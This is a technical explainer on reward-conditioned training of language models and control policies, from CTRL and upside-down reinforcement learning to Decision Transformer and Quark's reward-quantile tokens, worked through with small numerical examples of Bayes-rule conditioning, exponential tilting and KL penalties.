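# Reward-Token Conditioning: Quark, Decision Transformer and the Limits of Learning from Labelled Outcomes

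## Rewards, returns and next-token prediction

Reward conditioning trains a machine-learning model on good and bad examples together. Each example has a label for how well it scored, and the model learns which outputs go with which label. The operator then gives the trained model the best label to prompt it for a high-scoring output. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to video games and simulated robots, and *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied it to language models that wrote toxic or repetitive text.

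A reward token is a label for a reply's score, written into a language model's input. Suppose a model has written three replies to the question of why the sky is blue. The first is an insult, the second says only that air is blue, and the third explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. A scoring program rates them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. An engineer labels them "low", "medium" and "high", then trains the model to reproduce each reply from the question and its label. This makes the insult more likely after "low" and the explanation more likely after "high". After training on thousands of questions in this way, the engineer can give the model a new question with the label "high", and its reply should resemble the replies that scored well.

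### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by drawing one of them, adding it to the text and computing again. This is next-token prediction, and it makes the probability of a whole text x a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

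Training on a text means adjusting the network's parameters to increase the product of the text's next-token probabilities. When the text has a label c, each prediction also depends on c. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which trained a language model on labelled text, writes the resulting probability as p(x | c). Every factor in the product is now conditioned on c, but the training procedure stays the same.

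The other terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains them with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current situation, here the temperature. The *action* is what the system does, here switching the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "heater on below 70".

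An episode is one run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Suppose a thermostat takes a reading every minute for an hour and earns a reward of 1 each time the room is in range. If the room is in range 50 times, the return is 50. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards still to come, so if 20 of the 50 came in the first half hour, the return-to-go at that point is 30. Many textbooks use a discount factor to make later rewards count less. Murphy calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. Chen and colleagues add the rewards without a discount.

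*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues call this setting harder than the usual one because the system cannot try an action to see what happens. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data.

The last concept is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two are identical. The order of the distributions matters. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51 when p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0.37 when the two are swapped. Engineers who tune a language model on a score commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from their objective. Lambert explains that the score only approximates what people want,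 and a model that moves far from its starting point as it is tuned to raise the score can end up exploiting the score's errors.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and conditioning

Imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of language-model training as behaviour cloning of web text. The method is stable and simple, but it reproduces good and bad examples in the same proportions as the data. A model trained on the three replies about the sky without their labels would produce the insult about a third of the time when asked that question again. Imitation therefore needs good data, or someone to remove the bad examples.

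Reinforcement learning aims to increase the expected reward. Its feedback is less informative than that of ordinary supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer, because a score shows how well an action turned out but not which action would have been best. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes Barto and Dietterich, who considered in 2004 whether one could turn a reinforcement learning problem entirely into a supervised one and concluded: "In general, there is no way to do this."

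Two families of algorithm can learn from this poorer feedback. Policy-gradient methods sample actions, score them and change the policy directly. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest, each sample shifts the policy in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the explanation of the blue sky is weighted +0.4, the insult −0.4 and the middling reply 0. Zhang and colleagues list the high variance of these updates and the need for many samples among the method's drawbacks. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long a standard choice for tuning language models, limits how far one update can move the policy.

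The second family learns values. For each state and action, Q-learning estimates the return that would follow if the system took that action and then chose the best available action at every later step. It builds the estimate by adding the reward just received to the estimated value of the next state. This is a form of dynamic programming, since it works backwards from later states to earlier ones. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. Because each estimate depends on others, errors can spread. Chen and colleagues describe this error propagation and the overestimation of values as the traditional difficulties of learning from fixed data.

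Reward conditioning takes its training objective from imitation and its labels from reinforcement learning. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) explain in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that even a mediocre trajectory is a perfect example of how to earn the reward it received, so ordinary supervised learning can use every trajectory. However, nothing in the objective pushes the reward upwards. A perfectly trained model would produce bad outputs on request as faithfully as good ones, so any improvement has to come from the label that the operator chooses at use. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally maximise the expected return, though it can reach high returns in practice.

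### From control codes to rewards as commands

Language models were trained with labels of this form before the labels carried rewards. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text and placed a "control code" at the start of each sequence. The codes recorded facts that came with the text, mainly its source, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. Other codes marked a web address or a task such as translation. Users could combine codes. After the code for reviews, "Rating: 5.0" led the model to praise a hair product, while "Rating: 1.0" led it to complain about a flimsy phone case. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used high and low ratings to get positive and negative text from CTRL for comparison with its own method.

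The star rating already has the form of a reward token, but it records a customer's opinion of a product, and a furious one-star review may be an excellent piece of writing. Keskar and colleagues wanted to control style and content, and they did not score their text for quality.

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) uses the score as the label. A value function takes an action as input and predicts the reward, whereas Schmidhuber's network takes a reward as input and outputs an action. The label is a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time." No expert has to supply the training data, because any past behaviour fulfils some command. If a robot earned 7 points between step 40 and step 60, its action at step 40 was a correct response to the command "earn 7 points in 20 steps". Every pair of steps in a run yields such an example, so by Schmidhuber's count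 a run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million.

Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm and illustrated it with a world of four states. From state s₀, action a₁ earns 2 points and leads to s₁, while action a₂ earns 1 point and ends the episode. From s₁ the only action is a₃, which costs a point and also ends the episode. The experience available in this world fits into four commands:

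| State | Desired return | Steps allowed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

The action in the third row is a₁ because gaining 2 points and then losing 1 leaves 1. When several actions fit the same command, each gets a probability equal to its share of the matching past cases. In a world of realistic size, most combinations of state, return and time never occur in the data, so a neural network has to generalise to fill the gaps. During an episode, the algorithm updates the command by subtracting each reward from the desired return and one step from the time limit.

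Srivastava and colleagues trained their agent online. It began with random actions, kept its best episodes in memory and trained on them. It then attempted new episodes with target returns between the average of its best few episodes and one standard deviation above that average. It added the new episodes to the memory and repeated the cycle.

The form of the prediction matters too. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises the method as minimising the squared distance between the recorded action and the network's output, given the state and the reward. Schmidhuber describes a case in which such a loss fails. If steering hard left and steering hard right around an obstacle have earned the same high reward equally often, the network learns the average of the two and steers straight into the obstacle. A network that predicts a probability for each possible action avoids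 this problem, and language models already do this with tokens.

Kumar and colleagues arrived at the same idea independently in the same month. They tried two labels, the discounted return-to-go and the *advantage*. The advantage is how much better an action is expected to turn out than the policy's average action in the same state, and estimating that average requires a second network. The advantage label did substantially better on all four of their main benchmark tasks, and the resulting policies matched or beat PPO. On a simulated lunar landing, the advantage label scored 238, compared with the roughly 150 they cite for upside-down reinforcement learning. They also found that the network made much better use of the label when they multiplied it into the intermediate layers than when they appended it to the state.

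When Kumar and colleagues trained on fixed datasets from a half-trained policy, conditioning on advantage still improved on that policy, but conditioning on return did about as well as plain imitation. They acknowledged that their approach still trailed the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) later named this family of methods return-conditioned supervised learning and traced it to these two proposals of 2019.

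### One scored reply and many linked decisions

CTRL generated text, while the 2019 systems that took rewards as input played games and controlled simulated bodies. The same method can be used for both problems, but how well it works depends largely on a difference between them.

When a language model is tuned, an episode usually consists of one prompt and one reply, which gets a single score. The reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and one could treat each as an action, but the score applies to the whole reply and each token's only effect is to lengthen the text. In reinforcement learning, a problem where an action affects the reward but not the situation that comes next is called a contextual bandit. Lu and colleagues accordingly describe Quark's setting as a "one-step bandit environment", so the label on a reply refers only to that reply.

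In a control task, each action changes the state in which the next one is taken, and the environment may also be random. A return-to-go in the middle of an episode therefore depends on the current action, the behaviour policy's later actions and chance. A poor action can carry a high label if later actions make up for it. Schmidhuber recognised part of this problem and suggested that in random environments the command should use the expected reward instead of the observed one, so that a few lucky episodes would not skew what the network learns.

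High returns also become rarer as episodes get longer. If a random policy has an even chance of choosing correctly at each step, it gets a single step right half the time, but gets 20 steps in a row right only about once in a million episodes.

Control tasks occur in language as well as robotics. A language model that searches the web, runs code and reads the results before choosing its next action faces one. Zhang and colleagues formalise this as a task with many steps, a changing environment that the model only partly observes, and rewards that may arrive along the way or only at the end.

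## What conditioning on a reward label does to a model's outputs

A model trained on labelled examples learns a conditional probability, and Bayes' rule gives its exact form. Let x be the prompt, y a reply and r the label. Then

p(y | x, r) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) / p(r | x)

The term p(y | x) is the probability of the reply in the training data, ignoring the labels. The term p(r | x, y) is the probability that this reply earns the label, which is either 1 or 0 if the scoring program always gives the same text the same score. The denominator p(r | x) is the share of all replies to the prompt that earn the label. It is the same for every reply and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Conditioning on the label therefore makes each reply more or less common according to how likely it is to earn that label.

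If the original model gives a reply zero probability, conditioning on a reward label cannot raise it. Methods that pick the best of several samples also need the original model to give good replies enough probability, a requirement that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls coverage. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the problem is good replies that are too rare to appear in the data.

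The p in the formula is the distribution of the model's training data. Quark trains on replies the model wrote itself, so p(y | x) describes the model's own earlier behaviour. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) applies the formula to models trained on web text in which a special token marks the good passages. In that case p is the distribution of web text, and the trained model approximates the part that a scorer would rate as good.

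### Four replies and one label

Suppose a prompt has only four possible replies, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A scoring program gives them rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so higher-reward replies are less likely. The mean reward is 0.42.

An engineer labels every reply that scores at least 0.7 as "high" and conditions the model on that label. The first two replies score below 0.7, so their probabilities fall to 0. The other two always get the label, and their original probabilities add up to 0.3. Dividing each of those probabilities by 0.3 gives 0.667 for the third reply and 0.333 for the fourth, and the mean reward rises to 0.77. Both replies become more likely by the same factor, 1/0.3, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

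After conditioning on the label, the remaining reply that scores 0.7 is still twice as likely as the one that scores 0.9. A narrower label would distinguish them. Conditioning on a reward of exactly 0.9 gives a mean reward of 0.9, but the divergence rises to ln(10), about 2.30 nats, and only one training example in ten carries that label.

### Hard selection and smooth tilting

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the same four replies differently. It looks for the distribution with the highest value of

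expected reward − β · KL divergence from the original

where β sets the price of moving away from the original model. Korbak proves that the best possible distribution is proportional to p(y | x) · exp(reward/β), which is known as an exponential tilt. With β = 0.25, the exponential factor is about 1.5 for the worst reply and 37 for the best.

| Reply | Reward | Original | "At least 0.7" | Tilt, β = 0.25 |
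|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.34 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.37 |
| Mean reward | | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| KL from original (nats) | | 0 | 1.20 | 0.49 |

Conditioning on the label excludes every reply that doesn't earn it, while the tilt keeps every reply but makes better ones more likely relative to worse ones. As β grows, the tilted distribution approaches the original. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the single best reply. Korbak calls this distribution collapse and argues that it would be unwelcome even with a perfect reward, since a language model should be able to produce more than one text.

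An exponential tilt achieves the highest expected reward possible for a given KL divergence from the original distribution. Let p be a reply's original probability and q its new one. In a tilt, ln(q/p) rises linearly with reward. Moving a little probability from one reply to another changes expected reward in proportion to the difference in their rewards. It changes the divergence in proportion to the difference in their values of ln(q/p), because adding probability to a reply increases the divergence faster when q/p is already large. If the ratio of these two differences varies between pairs of replies, some combination of shifts raises expected reward without raising the divergence. In a tilt the ratio is the same for every pair, so no such improvement remains.

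*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves the converse, that among all distributions that reach a given mean reward, the tilt has the smallest divergence. In the example, conditioning on the label gives a mean reward of 0.77 at a divergence of 1.20 nats. A tilt with β of about 0.17 reaches the same mean at 0.86 nats, and a tilt that used the full 1.20 nats would reach a mean of 0.82. Conditioning on the label is less efficient because it removes the second reply and treats the third and fourth alike.

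With β = 0.25, the penalised objective is 0.42 for the original distribution, 0.47 for hard selection and 0.57 for the tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any distribution falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilt. Hard selection has a divergence of 0.42 nats, which accounts for its gap of 0.10 from the tilt's score.

These comparisons assume that every increase in reward matters. If 0.7 is a pass mark, hard selection is the better choice. Of all the distributions that always pass, it gives the one closest to the original, whereas the tilt in the table produces a failing reply 29% of the time. Korbak gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Conditioning on a "no curse words" label removes the replies that curse and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

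Conditioning can also reproduce a tilt exactly, in at least two ways. One is to assign the labels at random. Suppose the scoring program marks each reply "good" with probability exp((reward − 0.9)/0.25), which is 4%, 20%, 45% and 100% for the four replies. Conditioning on "good" using Bayes' rule then gives the last column of the table. Korbak uses this construction to argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference, in which the reward is evidence about which texts are wanted.

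The other way is to randomise the request. Kumar and colleagues maximise return under a limit on KL divergence. The solution keeps the data's distribution of trajectories for each return and tilts only the distribution of returns. A model with a separate label for each reward can therefore learn the trajectories for each return by ordinary supervised training. The operator then draws the label at random from the tilted distribution, which in the example gives 0.9 in 37% of cases, 0.7 in 34%, and so on. Because β affects only this draw, changing it takes no retraining.

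### From whole replies to single tokens

The formula concerns whole replies, but a language model chooses one token at a time, before anyone can score the result. Applying Bayes' rule to a single step shows what the label has to do there:

p(next token | text so far, r) = p(next token | text so far) · p(r | text so far + next token) / p(r | text so far)

Each token becomes more likely if it raises the chance that the finished reply will earn the label. When the token probabilities are multiplied together, the numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next, leaving p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) / p(r | x), the formula for the whole reply.

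Suppose that the first and fourth replies begin with "Because" and the second and third begin with "Light". Without a label, each opening has a probability of 0.5. After "Because", the chance of ending with a reward of at least 0.7 is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After "Light", it is 0.4. Under the label "high", the probability of "Because" is 0.5 · 0.2/0.3, or one third, and the probability of "Light" is two thirds. Only one reply with each opening has a reward that high, so the model produces the third reply with probability 0.667 and the fourth with probability 0.333, as before.

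In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in general that every distribution over whole sequences corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and vice versa. They take this as a partial explanation of how models that predict only the next token can plan ahead. The result depends on sampling tokens according to the model's probabilities. In the example, always taking the most likely token would produce "Light" every time, for a reward of 0.7 instead of an average of 0.77.

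### The same rule for actions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for control tasks. If μ is the behaviour policy, s the state, a the action and g the requested return, the ideal return-conditioned policy is

π(a | s, g) = μ(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

A delivery robot at a junction, for example, might have gone left in 80% of its recorded runs and right in 20%. Suppose 5% of the left runs and 40% of the right runs ended with a return of 10. Those are 4% and 8% of all runs, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 goes right two thirds of the time. It still goes left a third of the time, even though going right is eight times as likely to produce that return, because left turns were more common in the recorded runs.

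P(g | s, a) also depends on how the robot drove after the junction in the recorded runs, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of a turn followed by the best possible driving. If the robot usually drove poorly after turning right, the formula gives a right turn a lower probability, even if the robot drove better in a few of the runs.

As with tokens, choosing actions one at a time reproduces the conditional distribution of whole trajectories if the environment is deterministic. This can fail in a random environment, because the policy controls the actions but not the chance events that accompanied them in the data.

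### How a trained network departs from the formula

All of this assumes the model has learned the conditional probabilities exactly. A real network can ignore the label and still come close to the lowest possible training loss, because the label can reduce the loss only by as much information as it carries about the reply. With five equally common labels, this is at most ln(5), or about 1.6 nats, which averages 0.008 nats per token over a 200-token reply. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the label into their network's layers to make it harder to ignore.

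*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) tests for the problem directly in a model that generates molecules and receives the desired properties as prefix tokens. It measures the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the exact tilt. As a baseline, it also measures how far the untilted model, which does not use the condition, is from that tilt. The conditioned model did not match the exact tilt, and the paper suggests that a larger model or a richer mechanism than prefix tokens might narrow the gap.

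A network can also use the label but generalise badly from one label to another. Sharing parameters across labels can help because a model can learn grammar from bad replies and apply it to good ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a sufficiently simple and well-structured model can use low-return trajectories to learn about high-return ones. But the training loss is an average over the data, and a label found on 1% of the examples contributes about 1% of it, so the model may be accurate overall but poor on the label the operator wants. If the requested label never occurs with a given prompt, p(r | x) is zero and the formula is undefined, although the network still produces an output.

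In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) compared requested and actual outcomes in a variant of Decision Transformer that takes two targets, one for reward and one for the total cost of unsafe behaviour. The policies incurred more cost than requested in some tasks, much less in others, and erred in both directions in some. The researchers prove that, under assumptions that include a nearly deterministic environment, the gap consists mainly of a random error that varies smoothly with the target. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of training trajectories and grows with the square of the episode length. An operator can correct for it by trying a few targets and measuring the results, because the error is smooth. Their method does this while keeping the risk of unsafe trials low.

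Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, instead tried to make the model itself follow the formula more closely. They started from a language model trained with labels for helpfulness, correctness and three other attributes, and observed that such training does not guarantee that replies match the requested labels. They sampled ten replies from this model for each of 20,000 prompts. They used Bayes' rule to compute each reply's ideal weight, with a separate language model for p(y | x) and a reward model for p(r | x, y), and then trained the labelled model towards those weights. Two rounds raised its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.17 to 8.28. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed level or fell slightly, so the correction made little difference to overall quality.

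### One round and many rounds

Even with a perfect model, a single round of labelling and training can make a reply more likely by a factor of at most 1/p(r | x), because p(r | x, y) is never more than 1. If the label covers the best fifth of the replies to a prompt, the factor is at most five, and the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln(5). An excellent reply with a probability of one in a million rises to at most five in a million, so the operator will probably never see it. A narrower label raises this limit but leaves fewer examples to learn from. Guidance, which amplifies the label's effect at sampling time, can exceed the limit.

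The alternative is to sample from the improved model, score and label the new samples, and retrain. This works only if the threshold for "high" rises. In the four-reply example, every reply from the conditioned model scores at least 0.7, so a second round with the same threshold would change nothing. If "high" now means the best third of the new samples, only the reply that scores 0.9 qualifies, and the mean reward rises from 0.77 to 0.9. If "high" always means the best fifth, the one-in-a-million reply could eventually make up most of the output, but only after at least nine rounds.

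Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a related loop that already operates on the web. An image generator offers a user four pictures, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in the training data of later models. Under the paper's assumption that users choose each picture with probability proportional to exp(reward), one round multiplies any picture's probability by less than the number of candidates, in this case four. As the number of candidates grows, the multiplier approaches a constant times exp(reward). In that limit, t rounds give the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t. Four such rounds on the four replies would produce the last column of the table, although nobody in the loop applies a penalty or computes a gradient of the reward.

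Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if each model trains only on the selected outputs of the previous one, the reward converges to the highest level that the first model could already reach, and all lower-scoring outputs disappear. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of exp(reward), so progress slows as the outputs become alike. The proof assumes that each model reproduces its training data exactly. A real network generalises, so over several rounds it may also produce replies, good or bad, that the first model would almost never have written.

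## How Quark trains a model with reward-quantile tokens

Quark (short for Quantized Reward Konditioning) repeats the cycle of sampling, labelling and retraining, and the reward needed for the best label rises as the model improves. Lu and colleagues designed it to remove an unwanted behaviour, such as writing toxic text, from a language model that has finished its main training. It needs the original model, a set of prompts and a reward function that scores each reply.

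### The training loop

Quark begins by filling a data pool. The original model writes a reply to each training prompt and the reward function scores it, so each entry contains a prompt, a reply and a reward. For their toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues used 85,000 prompts and scored the replies with Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Their scale runs from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic).

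The pool can also start with text from other sources, which helps if the original model would almost never write a good reply. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, used an extension of Quark to teach a small model to explain its answers to questions. They added to the pool explanations written by GPT-3, a much larger model.

Quark then sorts the pool by reward and divides it into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token, from r₁ for the worst replies to r_K for the best. Lu and colleagues used five quantiles for toxicity and sentiment and eight for repetition. The reward tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary, and each has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. The model starts with no information about the tokens' order, so it has to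 learn from the examples that r₅ is better than r₄. GPT-2 large, the model in the toxicity experiment, uses 1,280 numbers per token, so five reward tokens add only 6,400 parameters to about 774 million.

Separate embeddings also let developers remove individual labels. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the embeddings of the most toxic quantiles before releasing a model, so that users could not request toxic text with those tokens. They expect this to make toxic text rarer, but not to rule it out.

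Training then starts from a copy of the original model and uses the replies in every quantile, with each reply's reward token placed before the prompt.

After a period of training, the model writes a new reply to every prompt, with r_K placed in front of the prompt. The reward function scores these replies, and the algorithm adds them to the pool and re-sorts it before training resumes. Each new reply gets its token from its score, regardless of which token the model was given when writing it. If the model writes an insult after r₅, the insult goes back into the pool under a low token, and training on it corrects the mistake.

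Lu and colleagues call this step exploration, and they use the best reward token because it directs sampling towards the most promising replies. Exploration works with any method of drawing text tokens. For the repetition task, they generated half of the samples by always picking the most likely next token, because this method produces the most repetition. The toxicity run had 16 rounds of exploration over 8,000 parameter updates, or one every 500. After training, the operator puts r_K in front of each new prompt.

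### The training objective

Quark looks for the parameters θ that maximise the average, over the labelled pool, of

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β · Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t, r_k) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, x is the prompt, y is the reply and y_<t is the part of the reply before token t. To draw an example, the algorithm picks k at random from 1 to K and picks an entry from quantile k. Because the quantiles are equally large, every reward token gets the same share of training. With K = 5, a fifth of the examples carry the best token, so the token the operator will request is never rare in the pool as a whole.

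The first term is ordinary next-token prediction with a reward token in the input. The reward affects training only through k.

The second term keeps the model close to the original. At each position in the reply, it compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. The original model sees the prompt and the reply so far, but no reward token. The term's weight, β, was 0.05 for toxicity and 0.01 for repetition.

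The direction of Quark's KL divergence makes the penalty larger for losing old behaviour than for gaining new behaviour. The formula weights each token by its probability under the original model, so the penalty is large when the new model has nearly stopped using a token that the original used often. Suppose the original model gives an insulting word a probability of 0.1 at some point in a reply, and training cuts this to 0.001. The divergence is 0.37 nats in Quark's direction and 0.10 in the other. If the word's probability falls further, Quark's penalty grows without limit, while the other never exceeds 0.105. If training instead raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the two figures swap.

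Reinforcement learning on language models usually penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RAFT* that this stops the tuned model from giving much probability to replies that the original would hardly ever have written. Their method repeatedly samples several replies to each prompt and trains on the best one.

Because of its direction, Quark's penalty also has a simple effect on an ideal model. For a given prompt, token and partial reply, let q be the distribution of the next token among the matching entries in the pool. Apart from a constant, the objective is then the sum over all possible next tokens of (q + β · p₀) · log p_θ, and the best solution is

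p_θ = (q + β · p₀) / (1 + β)

With β = 0.05, this is an average that gives about 95% of the weight to the quantile's replies and 5% to the original model. An insult with a probability of 0.1 in the original model that never occurs in the best quantile would keep a probability of about 0.005. The penalty in reinforcement learning leads to an exponential tilt instead, because it uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction and is combined with an expected reward.

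Quark computes the KL divergence exactly by summing over all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, for which both models already produce probabilities. PPO-based tuning commonly uses an estimate that takes less computation, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the one token the model drew. This estimate is noisy. In the example of the insulting word, an estimate based on draws from the original model would be 4.6 one time in ten and −0.1 otherwise, and only the average over many draws would approach 0.37. Lu and colleagues suspect that this noise explains why the one-token version gave them worse results.

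Another reason, suggested by the algebra, is that the one-token version of the penalty would not hold the model near the original. The original model's probability for the recorded token is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. The remaining term, β · log p_θ for the recorded token, is a smaller copy of the objective's first term, so it would push the model harder towards the sample.

The code listing in Quark's appendix computes the reverse of the KL divergence in the paper's formula, so anyone who reimplements Quark should check the direction. The listing passes the original model's log-probabilities to PyTorch's KL function as the first argument and the trained model's as the second, and the function averages over the second distribution.

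### Two rounds with ten replies

Suppose there are ten prompts and five quantiles. The original model writes ten replies with a mean reward of 0.52, and each token goes to two of them. After training, the model is given the same prompts with r₅ in front and writes ten new replies with a mean reward of 0.81. The pool now has 20 replies, so each token goes to four.

| Token | Rewards in round 1 | Mean | Old replies in round 2 | New replies in round 2 | Mean |
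|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.12, 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40 | none | 0.27 |
| r₂ | 0.31, 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48, 0.55, 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| r₃ | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.79 | 0.72 |
| r₄ | 0.63, 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 | 0.85 |
| r₅ | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.96 | 0.93 |

Seven of the ten old replies move to a lower token, although their text and rewards have not changed. The reply that scored 0.63 drops from the second-best token to the second-worst. Only three of the ten new replies receive r₅, the token the model was given when it wrote them.

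A reward token therefore marks a reply's rank in the current pool and does not correspond to a fixed score. In the first round, r₅ requires a reward of at least 0.82, and in the second at least 0.90. Replies labelled r₄ have rewards of 0.63 to 0.70 in the first round and 0.82 to 0.88 in the second, so the model has to revise what it has learned about every token. In the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues saw toxicity fall during training under all five tokens, even the worst. An operator who wants a reply of middling toxicity therefore cannot rely on r₃ to produce one. By contrast, the labels in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) are ordinary words from "low" to "high", which mostly stand for fixed scores on a rubric.

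Lu and colleagues add new replies to the pool before sorting it and assigning tokens, so no reply gets a lower reward token than one that scored worse. Ramnath and colleagues describe a version of Quark that assigns tokens to new replies before they join the pool. In the example, the old reply that scored 0.82 would then keep r₅, while a new reply that scored 0.91 would get r₄.

Keeping every old reply makes the best token, r₅, less selective over time. If each round adds one reply per prompt, the pool contains 16 equal batches after 15 additions, and its top fifth equals 3.2 batches. If each batch is better than the one before, r₅ covers everything in the latest three and no longer separates the best new replies from the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) also divides a pool into quantiles by reward, but deletes each sample after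 a fixed number of rounds. The stated aim is to avoid training too much on early data, but deletion would also keep the best token selective.

### Why Quark uses ranks

PPO usually trains a separate value network to predict the baseline, and Lu and colleagues note that such additional models often double the number of parameters to train. Quark gets a similar comparison by sorting replies by reward. If the baseline were the policy's mean reward, the reply that scored 0.63 would be 0.11 above it in the first round and 0.18 below it in the second. Quark reflects the same drop by changing the reply's token from r₄ to r₂.

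Using ranks also makes training insensitive to the scale of the reward. Multiplying all the rewards by 100, or squaring them if none is negative, changes no labels, and one enormous reward has no more influence than any other in the best quantile. Lu and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to variance in the rewards. Quark doesn't need PPO's limit on the size of each policy update or its schedule for adjusting the KL penalty during training. Dong and colleagues also select replies by rank, partly to make their method less sensitive to the reward's scale.

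However, Quark ignores how much the rewards differ. It would split a pool with rewards between 0.950 and 0.951 into five quantiles just as it would a pool with rewards between 0 and 1, and the labels might then reflect little except noise in the scoring program. Rewards with few possible values also cause problems. If a test gives 1 to the 30% of replies that pass and 0 to the rest, r₅ contains only passes, while r₄ contains equal numbers of passes and failures.

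Apart from ranking, most of Quark comes from earlier methods. The penalty for moving away from the original model comes from tuning language models with PPO, and the learned token in front of the prompt comes from control codes like those in CTRL. Decision Transformer contributed the idea of giving the model the desired reward before it produces anything. Quark adds exploration, which Decision Transformer lacks because it learns from a fixed dataset. It also drops returns over many steps, so it has no return-to-go to update.

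### Prompts that rarely earn the best token

PPO's value network can also take the prompt into account. It can learn that replies to a hostile prompt usually score badly, and a score that is average across all prompts then counts as better than expected for that one. Lu and colleagues rank each reply by how high its reward is "compared to others in the data pool". Their algorithm sorts the whole pool without grouping replies by prompt, so Quark's ranking doesn't adjust for prompts that usually get low scores. This last point is an inference from the algorithm, not one of their findings.

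Suppose the ten first-round replies in the table came from only two prompts. Replies to a hostile prompt scored 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.55, while those to a friendly prompt scored 0.48, 0.63, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90. Both replies labelled r₅ answer the friendly prompt, and the best reply to the hostile prompt gets r₃. If the operator later puts r₅ in front of the hostile prompt, that combination is absent from the training data, and Bayes' rule does not define a distribution over replies to it.

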